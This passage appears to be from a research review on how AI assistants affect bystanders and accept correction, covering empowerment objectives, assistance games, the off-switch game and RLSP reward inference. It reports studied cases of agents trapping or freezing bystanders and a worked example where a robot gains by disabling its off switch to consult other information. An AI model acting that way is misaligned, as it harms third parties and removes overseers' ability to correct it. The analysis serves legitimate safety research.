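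In one grid, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It freed the user by pushing a box to one side, which trapped the bystander in a hallway, and it never pulled the box back. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more often as training went on. The results held for all four measures of control or choice that Yang and colleagues tried.

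They then generated 110 versions of the hallway grid with different positions for the goal and for a key that each person had to collect first. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway. So the effect does not depend on one particular placement of the goals, but the test does not show how common it is in other layouts, because the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version. Yang and colleagues note that the effect requires a bottleneck. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, leaves the question of users disempowering other users to future work.

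The bystander fared much better with an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user.

The assistant's objective has no baseline, but claiming that the assistant harmed the bystander requires one. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's position with its position alongside an assistant that acted at random. A later version of the paper explicitly defines disempowerment relative to a reference assistant. Someone has to choose that reference, and a bystander could count as harmed relative to an assistant that keeps the hallway clear but not relative to one that stands in the way.

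Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone the agent affects. They measure a person's power by how many possible goals the person could attain and how reliably, so someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. They then combine the bits I₁, I₂, … of all the people into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · Iₕ)

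where the sum runs over people h, and ξ sets how strongly the objective favors those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 give about 0.91. A simple sum would be 6 in both cases, so an assistant that maximized it would have no reason to prefer the equal split.

Heitzig and Potham argue from an analysis of simplified situations that their objective would lead an agent to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave experiments to a companion paper. The objective has no baseline, so a person's own irreversible choices still reduce measured power. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can achieve a goal that requires the uneaten dish. An agent that kept the dish away would preserve those goals but prevent the customer from achieving the goal of eating it. Which effect is larger depends on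 the list of possible goals and on the agent's model of how people pursue them.

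## When does an agent unsure of its principal's wishes stop other people?

An agent that values open options for their own sake keeps the sushi from the customer in case a future task needs it. An agent that can learn what its principal wants can ask instead. It has less reason to block someone permanently, but it now has a reason to delay people while it finds out.

### The assistance game

An assistance game models a person and an agent who share a reward that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defined it with these parts:

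- a set of world states and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of reward parameters θ, each of which picks out one reward function
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins by randomly drawing the starting state and θ from the prior, and only the person sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act and see what the other did. If the person likes coffee, the agent earns reward when the person has coffee, not when the agent has it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, so the agent sees the person's action before choosing its own.

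The 2016 paper proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's posterior over θ. The agent uses the past only to learn about θ, so it doesn't need to keep track of how the world started or how it would have gone without the agent.

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on such games used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. That environment still has only one person and one assistant.

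### Comparing outcomes without a baseline

The agent ranks plans by expected reward, Σ P(θ) · V(plan; θ), where V(plan; θ) is the total reward the plan would earn if θ were true. Suppose somebody adds a constant c(θ) to every total under θ. Each plan then gains Σ P(θ) · c(θ). No plan can change which θ is true, so all plans gain the same amount and the agent chooses as before. It doesn't matter which outcome counts as zero. (Planning for the worst case is different, because a constant can change which θ is worst.)

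This holds for constants added to the total, but a constant added at every step can matter if the agent controls how long it runs. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed a related problem in their design, which adds the expected welfare of others to the agent's reward when it finishes. If that welfare is negative, the agent can avoid the loss by never finishing. They proved that the agent finishes if it loses reward at every step, does not discount, and always has some way to finish.

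The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling all the rewards under one θ doubles that hypothesis's weight in the average. The agent doesn't need a zero point, but someone still has to decide how the units of different hypotheses compare.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, connected assistance games with impact penalties. They built on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which treats the unknown reward as a hidden part of the agent's decision problem. In their version, the agent learns nothing about the reward until the person reveals it, which happens with probability h at each step. Until then, the best policy is one that maximises

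R̄(sₜ) − (h / (1 − h)) · E[V(s′ₜ) − V(sₜ)]

with a discount factor of (1 − h)γ. Here R̄ is the average reward function under the prior, V(s) is what the agent could earn from state s once it knew the true reward, and s′ₜ is the state after t steps of a baseline policy.

The baseline in this formula has no effect on the agent's behaviour, although the formula looks like an impact penalty with an initial inaction baseline. The agent cannot change s′ₜ, so subtracting V(s′ₜ) takes the same amount off every plan's score. In an ordinary impact penalty, the baseline affects behaviour because the max(·, 0) or the absolute value treats gains differently from losses. With a plain difference, the agent would have no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, since an intact vase leaves more tasks possible. It would still keep the sushi for the same reason.

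Turner and colleagues also tested whether attainable utility does well by this standard. They trained one agent with that penalty and one without it in the Options and Damage gridworlds, revealed a new reward function at step 10, and scored each agent on what it had earned and could still earn. Over 1,000 random reward functions, the penalised agent did better on 78% in Options but only 49% in Damage, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed. Neither gridworld tests interference. Turner and colleagues derived no existing penalty from the game, and called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

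### Pausing someone to ask

An example with invented numbers shows how learning gives the office robot a reason to interfere. A colleague is about to wipe a whiteboard covered in notes that nobody has copied. With probability p, the robot's principal wants the board clean, and wiping it is worth +1. Otherwise the principal needs the notes, and wiping them is worth −1. Leaving the board alone is worth 0.

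If the robot lets the colleague carry on, the expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The robot can instead block the colleague, which subtracts 0.1, and ask the principal. If it then steps aside only when the principal wants the board clean, the expected value is p − 0.1. Blocking the colleague without ever asking gives −0.1.

| p | Let it happen | Block for good | Pause and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
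| 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.85 |

At p = 0.6, the robot stops the colleague even though it thinks the colleague is probably doing what the principal wants. It lets the colleague carry on only if p is above 0.9. Adding 7 to both outcomes under the hypothesis that the principal wants a clean board would raise all three values in the p = 0.6 row by 4.2, so the robot's choice would not change.

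A robot that could not ask would block the colleague only if p were below 0.45. The ability to ask therefore doubles the range of p in which the robot interferes, but it also replaces every permanent block with a pause.

More generally, if a bad wipe costs L and a pause costs c, the robot prefers pausing to letting go when

(1 − p) · L > c

The benefit of a good wipe doesn't affect the robot's decision, because the colleague can still wipe the board after the pause. If the notes were worth 100 instead of 1 and the loss from the pause stayed at 0.1, the robot would interrupt unless p exceeded 0.999. The benefit would matter if the colleague might give up and go home, because the pause could then prevent the wipe.

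The robot prefers pausing to its default of doing nothing. This preference comes from maximising expected reward, which gives the default no built-in advantage over the robot's other options, and not from a badly chosen baseline.

### The link with the off switch

The same reasoning can make an agent accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

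Suppose the robot itself proposes to wipe the board, with p = 0.6. Acting at once is worth 0.2 and switching itself off is worth 0. If the principal always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6, because the robot then wipes the board only when the principal wants it clean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a fully rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

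The robot leaves the off switch alone and stops the colleague because in both cases the principal's response is informative. Making the robot less certain strengthens both incentives. In the whiteboard example, lowering p from 0.95 to 0.6 makes the robot more willing to accept the principal's correction, but it also starts interrupting colleagues. A designer who adds uncertainty to keep an agent correctable may also get more interference.

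Too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful even when no colleagues are involved. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell et al., the robot produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted.

People also make mistakes. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the 2016 paper gives the advantage of waiting as

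Δ = σ² · E[g] − |μ| · P(C)

where g is how fast the person's chance of saying yes rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting pays if the robot is unsure and the person's choices follow U closely. Their counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and a toddler's use of a big red button would say little about the driving, so the car should not offer one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that with a person of limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, though not always enough.

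The agent may also stop its principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that their robot has only one source of information, the person at the switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide. Suppose the principal answers correctly 80% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4. If the robot could disable the switch and look up the right answer in a reliable diary, and doing both reduced its payoff by a total of 0.1, it would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

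### The other person's choice as evidence

The colleague has chosen to wipe the board, and that choice may say something about what the principal wants. Colleagues often know whose notes are whose. Suppose the robot started with a probability of 0.6 that wiping is good, and thinks the colleague would wipe the board 80% of the time if the principal wanted it clean but only 10% of the time if the principal needed the notes. By Bayes' rule,

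p = 0.6 · 0.8 / (0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.1) ≈ 0.92

This is above 0.9, so the robot lets the colleague carry on. From this starting point, the robot does so only if the colleague is more than six times as likely to wipe a board the principal wants clean as one the principal needs.

If the robot models the colleague as someone who wipes boards at random, the choice carries no information and p stays at 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that, with an off switch, a robot that treats the person's choice as random with fixed probabilities never does better by waiting than by following its own best guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the related point that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done had they wanted something else.

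The principal's answer may be wrong too. If it is correct with probability q, pausing is worth p + q − 1.1. The robot therefore prefers pausing to letting the colleague go ahead only if it trusts the principal's answer clearly more than the colleague's judgement, with q exceeding p by more than 0.1.

The robot can treat choices as evidence without reintroducing a default. It usually lets competent people act because their actions are usually fine, and this presumption comes from a model of how people choose, which the designer has to supply or let the robot learn. The presumption covers only things that someone chose. If a leaking pipe is about to ruin the notes, the leak reflects nobody's judgement, so the robot has every reason to stop it. An inaction baseline would treat the leak and the colleague's action alike.

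### The other person's interests

So far the robot has treated the colleague only as a source of information. Suppose the colleague loses 0.5 by waiting and the robot gives this loss a weight w. The total loss from the pause is then 0.1 + 0.5w. At p = 0.6, the robot lets the colleague carry on once w exceeds 0.6.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested such weights in a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box and needed the same key. Their learning agent earned its own reward plus a weight times the second agent's reward.

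| Weight on the second agent | What the learning agent does | Own reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | waits while the other uses the key | −33 | −25 |

Even a small weight ended the worst obstruction, because the agent lost only 1 by returning the key and spared the other agent a loss of 90. A weight above 1 only moved the waiting from one agent to the other.

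Caring about one person can also be a reason to obstruct another. In a second example from the same work, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the owner no weight, it cuts through the garden. If it gives the owner a weight of 1, it walks around. At a weight of 10, it builds a fence, which carries a penalty of 50 and forces the third agent to take the long way too.

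An agent that counts other people's interests needs no baseline if it only compares how everyone fares under each option, since adding the same constant to every option doesn't change their ranking. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' version that only avoids harm does need a baseline, because it compares outcomes with the starting state. Counting interests also requires a scale for comparing people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain reward on very different scales, and that it may be hard to choose weights that correct for this.

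If the colleague is also someone the robot serves, the problem becomes an assistance game with several principals. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that first watches people choose and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person may gain by choosing as if they cared more than they do, or cared about something else, which makes their choices worse evidence of what they want. This incentive is limited because people who choose badly to mislead the robot get less from those choices themselves. In a follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a mechanism under which honesty is each person's best strategy and no one person dictates the result.

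More recent theoretical work has mostly covered settings with one person. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives efficient learning algorithms for repeated games between one informed person and one assistant.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how assistants affect a bystander whom their objective leaves out. They compared assistants that maximise a user's empowerment with assistants that infer the user's goal, using four sets of abilities and 100 random layouts of a 5×5 grid for each set. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less control over the future than with an assistant that acts at random.

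| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, and did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

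The result doesn't test the whiteboard incentive, because none of these assistants stopped the bystander in order to ask the user something. It does show that inferring a principal's goal doesn't protect anyone else. The count again depends on which assistant is the reference. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. That bystander lost nothing compared with having an idle assistant.

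### A cost on obstruction

A designer could also penalize the robot directly for interfering with people. At p = 0.6, a total penalty above 0.4 would make it let the colleague carry on. The penalty would have to grow with the stakes, since a robot guarding notes worth 100 would accept a penalty of up to 40 to pause.

It is hard to decide what counts as getting in the way. Suppose the robot is already standing in front of the whiteboard, dusting the frame, when the colleague arrives. If it stays there, the colleague cannot reach the board. This counts as obstruction if the comparison is with an office that has no robot, but not if it is with the robot doing nothing from now on. A penalty for obstruction therefore needs a baseline, and the designer faces the same choice as with an impact penalty.

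Counting the colleague's lost time avoids this, because the colleague loses the same two minutes whether the robot got in the way or failed to move out of it.

### When the principal wants the agent to step in

In ten cases like the whiteboard at p = 0.6, the robot would on average save four boards that the principal needed and delay six colleagues unnecessarily. The ten pauses reduce the principal's total by 1, so the principal ends up 3 better off than with a robot that never interferes. If the numbers are right, the principal would want the robot to behave this way.

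Krakovna and colleagues' definition would still count each pause as interference, because it depends only on whether the agent gains by departing from the default. In an assistance game, the agent's departure is judged by whether it serves the principal. Most people would want a household robot to stop a visitor from shredding the only copy of a contract by mistake, but a robot with an inaction baseline has no reason to.

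An agent is at fault for stopping someone if it has misjudged what its principal wants. One likely error is a prior that leaves out some of the principal's preferences. The true reward covers everything the principal cares about, including how the robot treats colleagues, and many principals would rather lose some notes than have a robot police the office. If no θ in the prior represents that preference, the robot cannot learn it, however often people complain.

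A pause can also serve the principal but wrong the person it stops. The notes may belong to the colleague, who then has the right to wipe them whatever the principal prefers. In the one-person game, that right counts only if the principal cares about it.

The same question arises when someone other than the principal reaches for the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted their model to distinguish a person's decision from a random event such as lightning, which an agent has good reason to guard against. A stranger's decision falls between the two. If it gives no information about what the principal wants, a robot that expects to do good has a reason to stop the stranger. Stopping them may be right if they are a thief, but wrong if they are a passer-by who has noticed smoke. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned adding a second human as a possible extension of their game but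 did not analyse it.

### Undoing wanted effects

An agent that maximises expected reward has no baseline to return to, so it has no general reason to reverse its own work. Once the vase is safe, putting it back on the belt earns no reward unless the principal wants it broken. If the agent is unsure, it also does better to keep the vase intact while it waits, because it can still break the vase later.

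New evidence can still lead the robot to reverse something the principal wanted. Suppose the robot has delivered a book to a colleague who is about to take it abroad for good, and the robot was 95% sure that the principal wanted this. It then hears the principal ask where the book is, and its confidence falls to 60%. With the same payoffs as for the whiteboard, taking the book back and asking is worth 0.5, and letting it go is worth 0.2. If the principal only wanted to confirm the delivery, the robot has reversed a delivery the principal wanted, but it can give the book back to the colleague once the principal answers.

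The robot can also treat the book differently from the chair it moved to reach the shelf, which it could not do with an initial inaction baseline. It puts the chair back if it thinks the principal prefers the chair in its old place. But if its prior gives both positions the same expected reward, the robot leaves the chair where it is. To put the chair back, the robot needs some evidence that people wanted it in its old place, and the most obvious evidence is that somebody had put it there.

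## What is the reference point when rewards are inferred from the state of the world?

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) introduced Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), a method of inferring rewards from the state a robot finds when it starts up. By then, people have been arranging its surroundings for a while, so the state is evidence of what they want. If somebody put the chair by the desk, for example, they probably wanted it there. The robot doesn't need to watch anyone, because it works out from the state alone what people must have done to produce it.

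The state in which the robot finds the world, s₀, is also the starting-state baseline. RLSP learns what people care about from s₀ instead of penalizing every departure from it. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents interference in a world that changes on its own.

### Simulating the past

The robot assumes that before it started, one person, Alice, acted in the environment for T steps, from state s_−T to state s₀. Her reward for a state is θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ contains a weight for each. The robot also assumes that Alice was roughly rational, choosing an action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)), where Q is the total reward she could expect from then until the robot's arrival. She therefore nearly always took an action that was much better than the rest, and chose almost at random among actions that were about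 equally good.

The probability that a person with reward θ would have left the world in state s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s_−T) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over every possible past that ends in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each past. Alice's policy is π, and P is the dynamics, the rule for how the world moves from one state to the next.

An invented example shows how a whole vase becomes evidence. Alice walks past the vase T times, and each time she picks one of two equally quick routes, one of which would break it. A vase that is broken at the end is worth −w to her. Only one of the 2ᵀ possible sequences of routes leaves the vase whole, so

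p(whole | w) = 1 / (1 + (2ᵀ − 1) · e⁻ʷ)

The last column of the table gives the probability the robot assigns to Alice caring, if it initially thought w = 0 and w = 2 were equally likely.

| Times she passed | Vase whole if w = 0 | Vase whole if w = 2 | Belief that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.88 |

The robot learns from the difference between the two middle columns. If Alice would have left behind the same state however she felt about a carpet, there is no difference and the robot learns nothing about carpets.

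Shah and colleagues searched for the single θ that best explained s₀, given a Gaussian prior over the weights. They also tried sampling from the full posterior, but averaged the samples into one reward function and found this version slower and noisier. The agent they tested therefore plans with one estimate of Alice's reward, and doesn't use its remaining uncertainty to hedge or to ask her. It adds this estimate to the reward the designer wrote for the task:

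θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

(This λ weights the task, whereas the λ of attainable utility weights the penalty.)

### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues built five gridworld scenes to show what the method can and cannot do, and compared it with two penalties. Their deviation penalty grows with the distance between the current state's features and those of s₀, so its baseline is the starting state. Their version of relative reachability used the initial inaction baseline and ignored delay. They tuned λ for every method and told the RLSP robot where Alice had started.

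| Scene | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | breaks it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Toy train on a track | fails | breaks the train | avoids the train | avoids the train |
| Apple trees and a basket | no task to do | does nothing | does not harvest | harvests |
| Batteries, train in the task reward | keeps the train running | succeeds with a small penalty | succeeds with a small penalty | keeps the train running |
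| Batteries, train not in the task reward | lets the train stop | fails | fails | keeps the train running |
| Vase far from Alice's route | breaks it | avoids it | avoids it | breaks it |

In the train scene, the agent with the deviation penalty stepped on the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The RLSP robot put no weight on the train's position, since no preference about positions would help explain where the train was, but it put a negative weight on broken trains. The agent with the relative reachability penalty also avoided breaking the train, because breaking it is irreversible and the train keeps moving in the inaction baseline.

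In the battery scene, the robot has to cause a side effect that Alice wants. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. There are two when Alice begins and one when the robot arrives, with the train still running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she didn't want batteries, because seeing only that one state gave it almost no way to tell the two preferences apart. Both penalties counted using a battery as damage.

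In the apple scene, the specified reward was zero and the robot had to infer the task from two apples in a basket. No impact penalty could have led the robot to do this task, since a penalty only gives an agent reasons to hold back. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether they wanted a robot to take on tasks this way, because it might do the inferred task instead of the one Alice had set.

### Evidence or baseline

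Krakovna and colleagues discussed RLSP briefly in the 2019 revision of their paper. They wrote that RLSP uses the starting state as a baseline and that they therefore expected it to interfere in dynamic environments, but they did not test this.

The toy train is evidence against their description, because the agent whose baseline was s₀ interfered with the train and the RLSP robot did not. The far-away vase is clearer evidence, even though RLSP failed there. A starting-state baseline protects any vase that was whole at the start. The RLSP robot broke this one because Alice would never have come near it on any reasonable route, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the fact that it was intact.

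Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*. They built an agent that does not simulate the past and instead earns reward for keeping its features similar to those of s₀. They ran it on the same scenes alongside a new version of RLSP, which used the same features and behaved as the original had. The agent that stayed close to s₀ broke the train and would not use up batteries. It picked apples but avoided the furthest tree, because it also earned reward for staying near its starting position. It also broke the nearby vase, but only because of how vases were encoded. The relevant feature counted broken vases and was zero in s₀, so the agent ignored it.

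Krakovna and colleagues still have a point. Shah and colleagues noted that the inferred reward is very likely to rate s₀ as highly as any state, since the method assumes that Alice was aiming for it. A robot that followed only this reward would tend to do nothing. The train is also an easy case, because it returns to the same place and nothing is lost when it moves on. None of the five scenes includes another person who does something irreversible after the robot starts, as the customer does in the Sushi gridworld.

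### The sushi on the belt

Nobody seems to have run RLSP on the Sushi gridworld. Rohin Shah explained that the method depends on a person having been arranging the scene for some time, which the test scenes for relative reachability lack, so he expected it to fail on them as they stand. He thought that a version with good features and a realistic history would solve most of them. Both sides of the dispute are therefore making untested predictions, but the formula for p(s₀ | θ) gives some idea of what would happen.

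Suppose the robot knows how the restaurant works, and the kitchen put the dish on the belt a moment ago. The dish could not have reached the customer yet whatever Alice did, so the probability of finding it uneaten is 1 for every weight w she might place on uneaten dishes. With a prior centred on zero, the robot's best estimate of w stays at zero, and it has no reason to save the dish. But if Alice could have knocked the dish off the belt and didn't, the robot puts a negative weight on knocking it off, which gives it a reason to leave the dish alone.

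Now suppose the robot's model has no kitchen. In that model, a dish left on the belt soon gets eaten, so this one can have lasted five steps only if Alice held it back every time. If she had two options at each step, the calculation is the same as for the vase that she passed five times. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate of w is now about 0.92. Both routes to the goal are equally long, so any positive weight makes the robot take the dish.

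The robot sees the same dish in both cases and interferes only in the second. Krakovna and colleagues' prediction holds only for a robot with the wrong model of the world. RLSP therefore requires more modeling than either a starting-state baseline or an initial inaction baseline. The first needs no model of the world, and the second needs one only to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. An RLSP robot has to model both the world and a person acting in it, and simulate them over a past it never observed.

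Small errors in that model can cause interference where no one would look for it. In another of Shah's examples, a robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, so it concludes that Alice likes her vase dusty. It would then have a reason to stop anyone who came to wipe it. Such errors also affect other kinds of reward learning. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes how an inaccurate model of the world distorts the rewards a system learns from people's comparisons between trajectories.

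### What the robot has to assume about the past

To learn about Alice from s₀, the robot needs to know both the dynamics and the state she started from. If the basket was empty in s_−T, she has picked two apples, but if it already held two, she has picked none. The robot therefore uses s_−T as a starting-state baseline for measuring what Alice has achieved.

A robot will rarely know s_−T, so Shah and colleagues repeated their tests with a uniform prior over all possible past states. The inferred weights on apples and broken vases became smaller, because the robot now considered pasts in which Alice had done less or had never been near the vase. The robot still passed every scene it had passed before. It also stopped breaking the far-away vase, because Alice might have started at the other door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through that vase. They concluded that a designer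 doesn't need to choose this prior very carefully, but cautioned that this might hold only for their gridworlds.

The horizon T mattered more. When the robot assumed too short a past, it learned little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. Its performance fell towards that of a robot that follows only the specified reward. When it assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence. But it got worse at learning what to do, because someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples. It also did worse in the battery scene. If Alice had been acting for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function would explain that.

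T also sets when Alice's plans end. RLSP assumes that she was working toward the state the world was in at the moment the robot came on. Shah pointed out that a robot delivered the day before she moves house might infer that she loves having packing boxes in her living room. Such a robot would have a reason to obstruct the movers.

The robot's model of how Alice behaves provides another reference point. In the vase example, the robot compared the whole vase with what a person who didn't care would have left behind, and assumed that such a person picks routes at random. If there had been three routes past the vase and only one broke it, an indifferent Alice would have left it whole 13% of the time instead of 3%, and the robot's belief that she cares would fall from 0.86 to 0.80. If indifferent people mostly stay in their chairs, a whole vase is hardly evidence that she cares. The assumed behavior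 of an indifferent person plays roughly the same role in RLSP as the baseline policy does in an inaction baseline, and it depends on which actions the designer lists.

Real people also make mistakes, run short of time and share their surroundings with others. Lindner and colleagues noted that a messy room is weak evidence of how tidy Bob wants it to be if he has had no time to clean. They also noted that in any realistic environment many people shape the state together, each limited by what the others do, whereas RLSP attributes the whole state to one person. Some more recent work makes weaker assumptions about behaviour but needs records of it, not just the state it produced. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on human behaviour for which the rewards are already known, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of an agent that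 is still learning.

People benefit from some things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues gave the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it. A starting-state baseline would protect the oxygen if the deviation measure covered it.

The choice of features determines how much RLSP differs from a starting-state baseline. Suppose the designer provides only one feature, for whether a dish is on the belt, and none that distinguishes a dish somebody ate from one somebody knocked to the floor. Alice left the dish where it was, so the robot puts a positive weight on its being there. The robot gains nothing by knocking the dish off, but if it could stop the belt, it would have a reason to do so to keep the dish there. With no restriction on features, the problem extends to the whole state. Lindner and colleagues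 warned that a neural network that learns its own features from one observed state might learn a reward of 1 for s₀ and 0 for every other state, which is a starting-state baseline.

### The state as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a simpler way to read the same evidence. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to pressing an off switch, as a choice from a set of options that may never have been spelled out. When shoes stand in a neat row by the door, people have in effect chosen that state over the other states the hallway could have been in. The probability of the choice is

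P(s₀ | r) = exp(β · r̄(s₀)) / Σₛ exp(β · r̄(s))

where r̄(s) is the average reward of all the pasts that end in s, β measures how rational people are, and the sum runs over the possible states. (This β is again unrelated to the weight of an impact penalty.)

The original formula adds up the probabilities of the possible pasts, so a state that people could reach in many ways is likely even if nobody wanted it. Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those pasts instead, so the number of ways doesn't affect the result. In the vase example with β = 1, the probability of a whole vase is 0.88 for w = 2 and 0.5 for w = 0, however often Alice walked by. The robot's belief that she cares about the vase stays at 0.64, whereas the original formula raises it to 0.86 after five passes.

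The inference now depends on which states the sum includes. In the restaurant, the dish could not have been eaten yet. If the designer leaves the eaten dish out of the options, the robot learns nothing from finding it uneaten. If the designer includes it because customers do sometimes eat sushi, the robot concludes that people preferred the dish uneaten, which gives it a reason to take the dish off the belt. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged this risk for all implicit choices. Nobody observes the set of options, so the designer may get it wrong and the robot may learn worse rewards.

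### Simulated robots

The original algorithm considers every possible past, which is feasible only in a small gridworld. Lindner and colleagues replaced the full sum with a sample. Their version, Deep RLSP, starts at s₀ and runs time backward, using one neural network to guess Alice's last action and another to guess the state she was in before it. It then runs forward again from the state it has reached, with Alice acting on the robot's current estimate of θ. The update to θ is the difference between the two sets of features:

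features of the backward run − features of the forward run

If the vase in s₀ is whole but Alice wants it broken according to the current θ, the vase will be whole in the backward run and broken in the forward run. The update therefore raises the reward for whole vases. At each stage, the reference point is what Alice would have done if the robot's latest guess about her were true.

Lindner and colleagues tested this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with features that a network had learned. They trained a policy on the true reward, took a single state from one of its runs, and gave Deep RLSP only that state and access to the simulator. The table shows Deep RLSP's average returns over three seeds, next to those of the agent that tries to stay similar to the observed state.

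| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Staying similar to the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Run backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

Staying similar to the observed state worked better than Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks. A state in the simulator includes the speed of every joint, so a robot whose state is similar to a running robot's is also running. Of the two methods, only Deep RLSP came close to the original on a harder skill, in which a two-legged "cheetah" balances on its front leg. The results varied a lot between seeds, and for the pendulum the standard error was 299. These experiments tested copying skills, and Lindner and colleagues left avoiding side effects for later.

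Deep RLSP is less sensitive to T because its networks learn from many kinds of runs, not only those that began in s_−T exactly T steps earlier. Lindner and colleagues used T only to make the problem gradually harder, and stopped at ten steps because errors in the backward simulation build up. This training also means that the robot loses information about how the past began. It could then conclude that the world was always in state s₀ and Alice did nothing, which would fit a reward for keeping everything as it is. Lindner and colleagues did not see this happen, but thought that some applications might need information about the earlier state to prevent it.

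### Leaving a finished task finished

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes chores as ways in which people want their house to be different from how it is. θ_Alice usually favours keeping things close to s₀, so it conflicts with the task reward for a chore when the two are summed. Whether the robot undoes its own work depends on how it receives the task reward.

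Suppose Alice has kept a book on a shelf, θ_Alice gives the robot 0.2 for each step the book is there, and the robot's task is to bring the book to a colleague. In the scenes that Shah and colleagues tested, rewards depend only on the current state, so the robot would earn λ for each step the colleague has the book. The robot delivers the book and leaves it with the colleague if λ is above 0.2, and never moves it if λ is below 0.2. The comparison is the same at every step, so the robot has no reason to deliver the book and then fetch it back.

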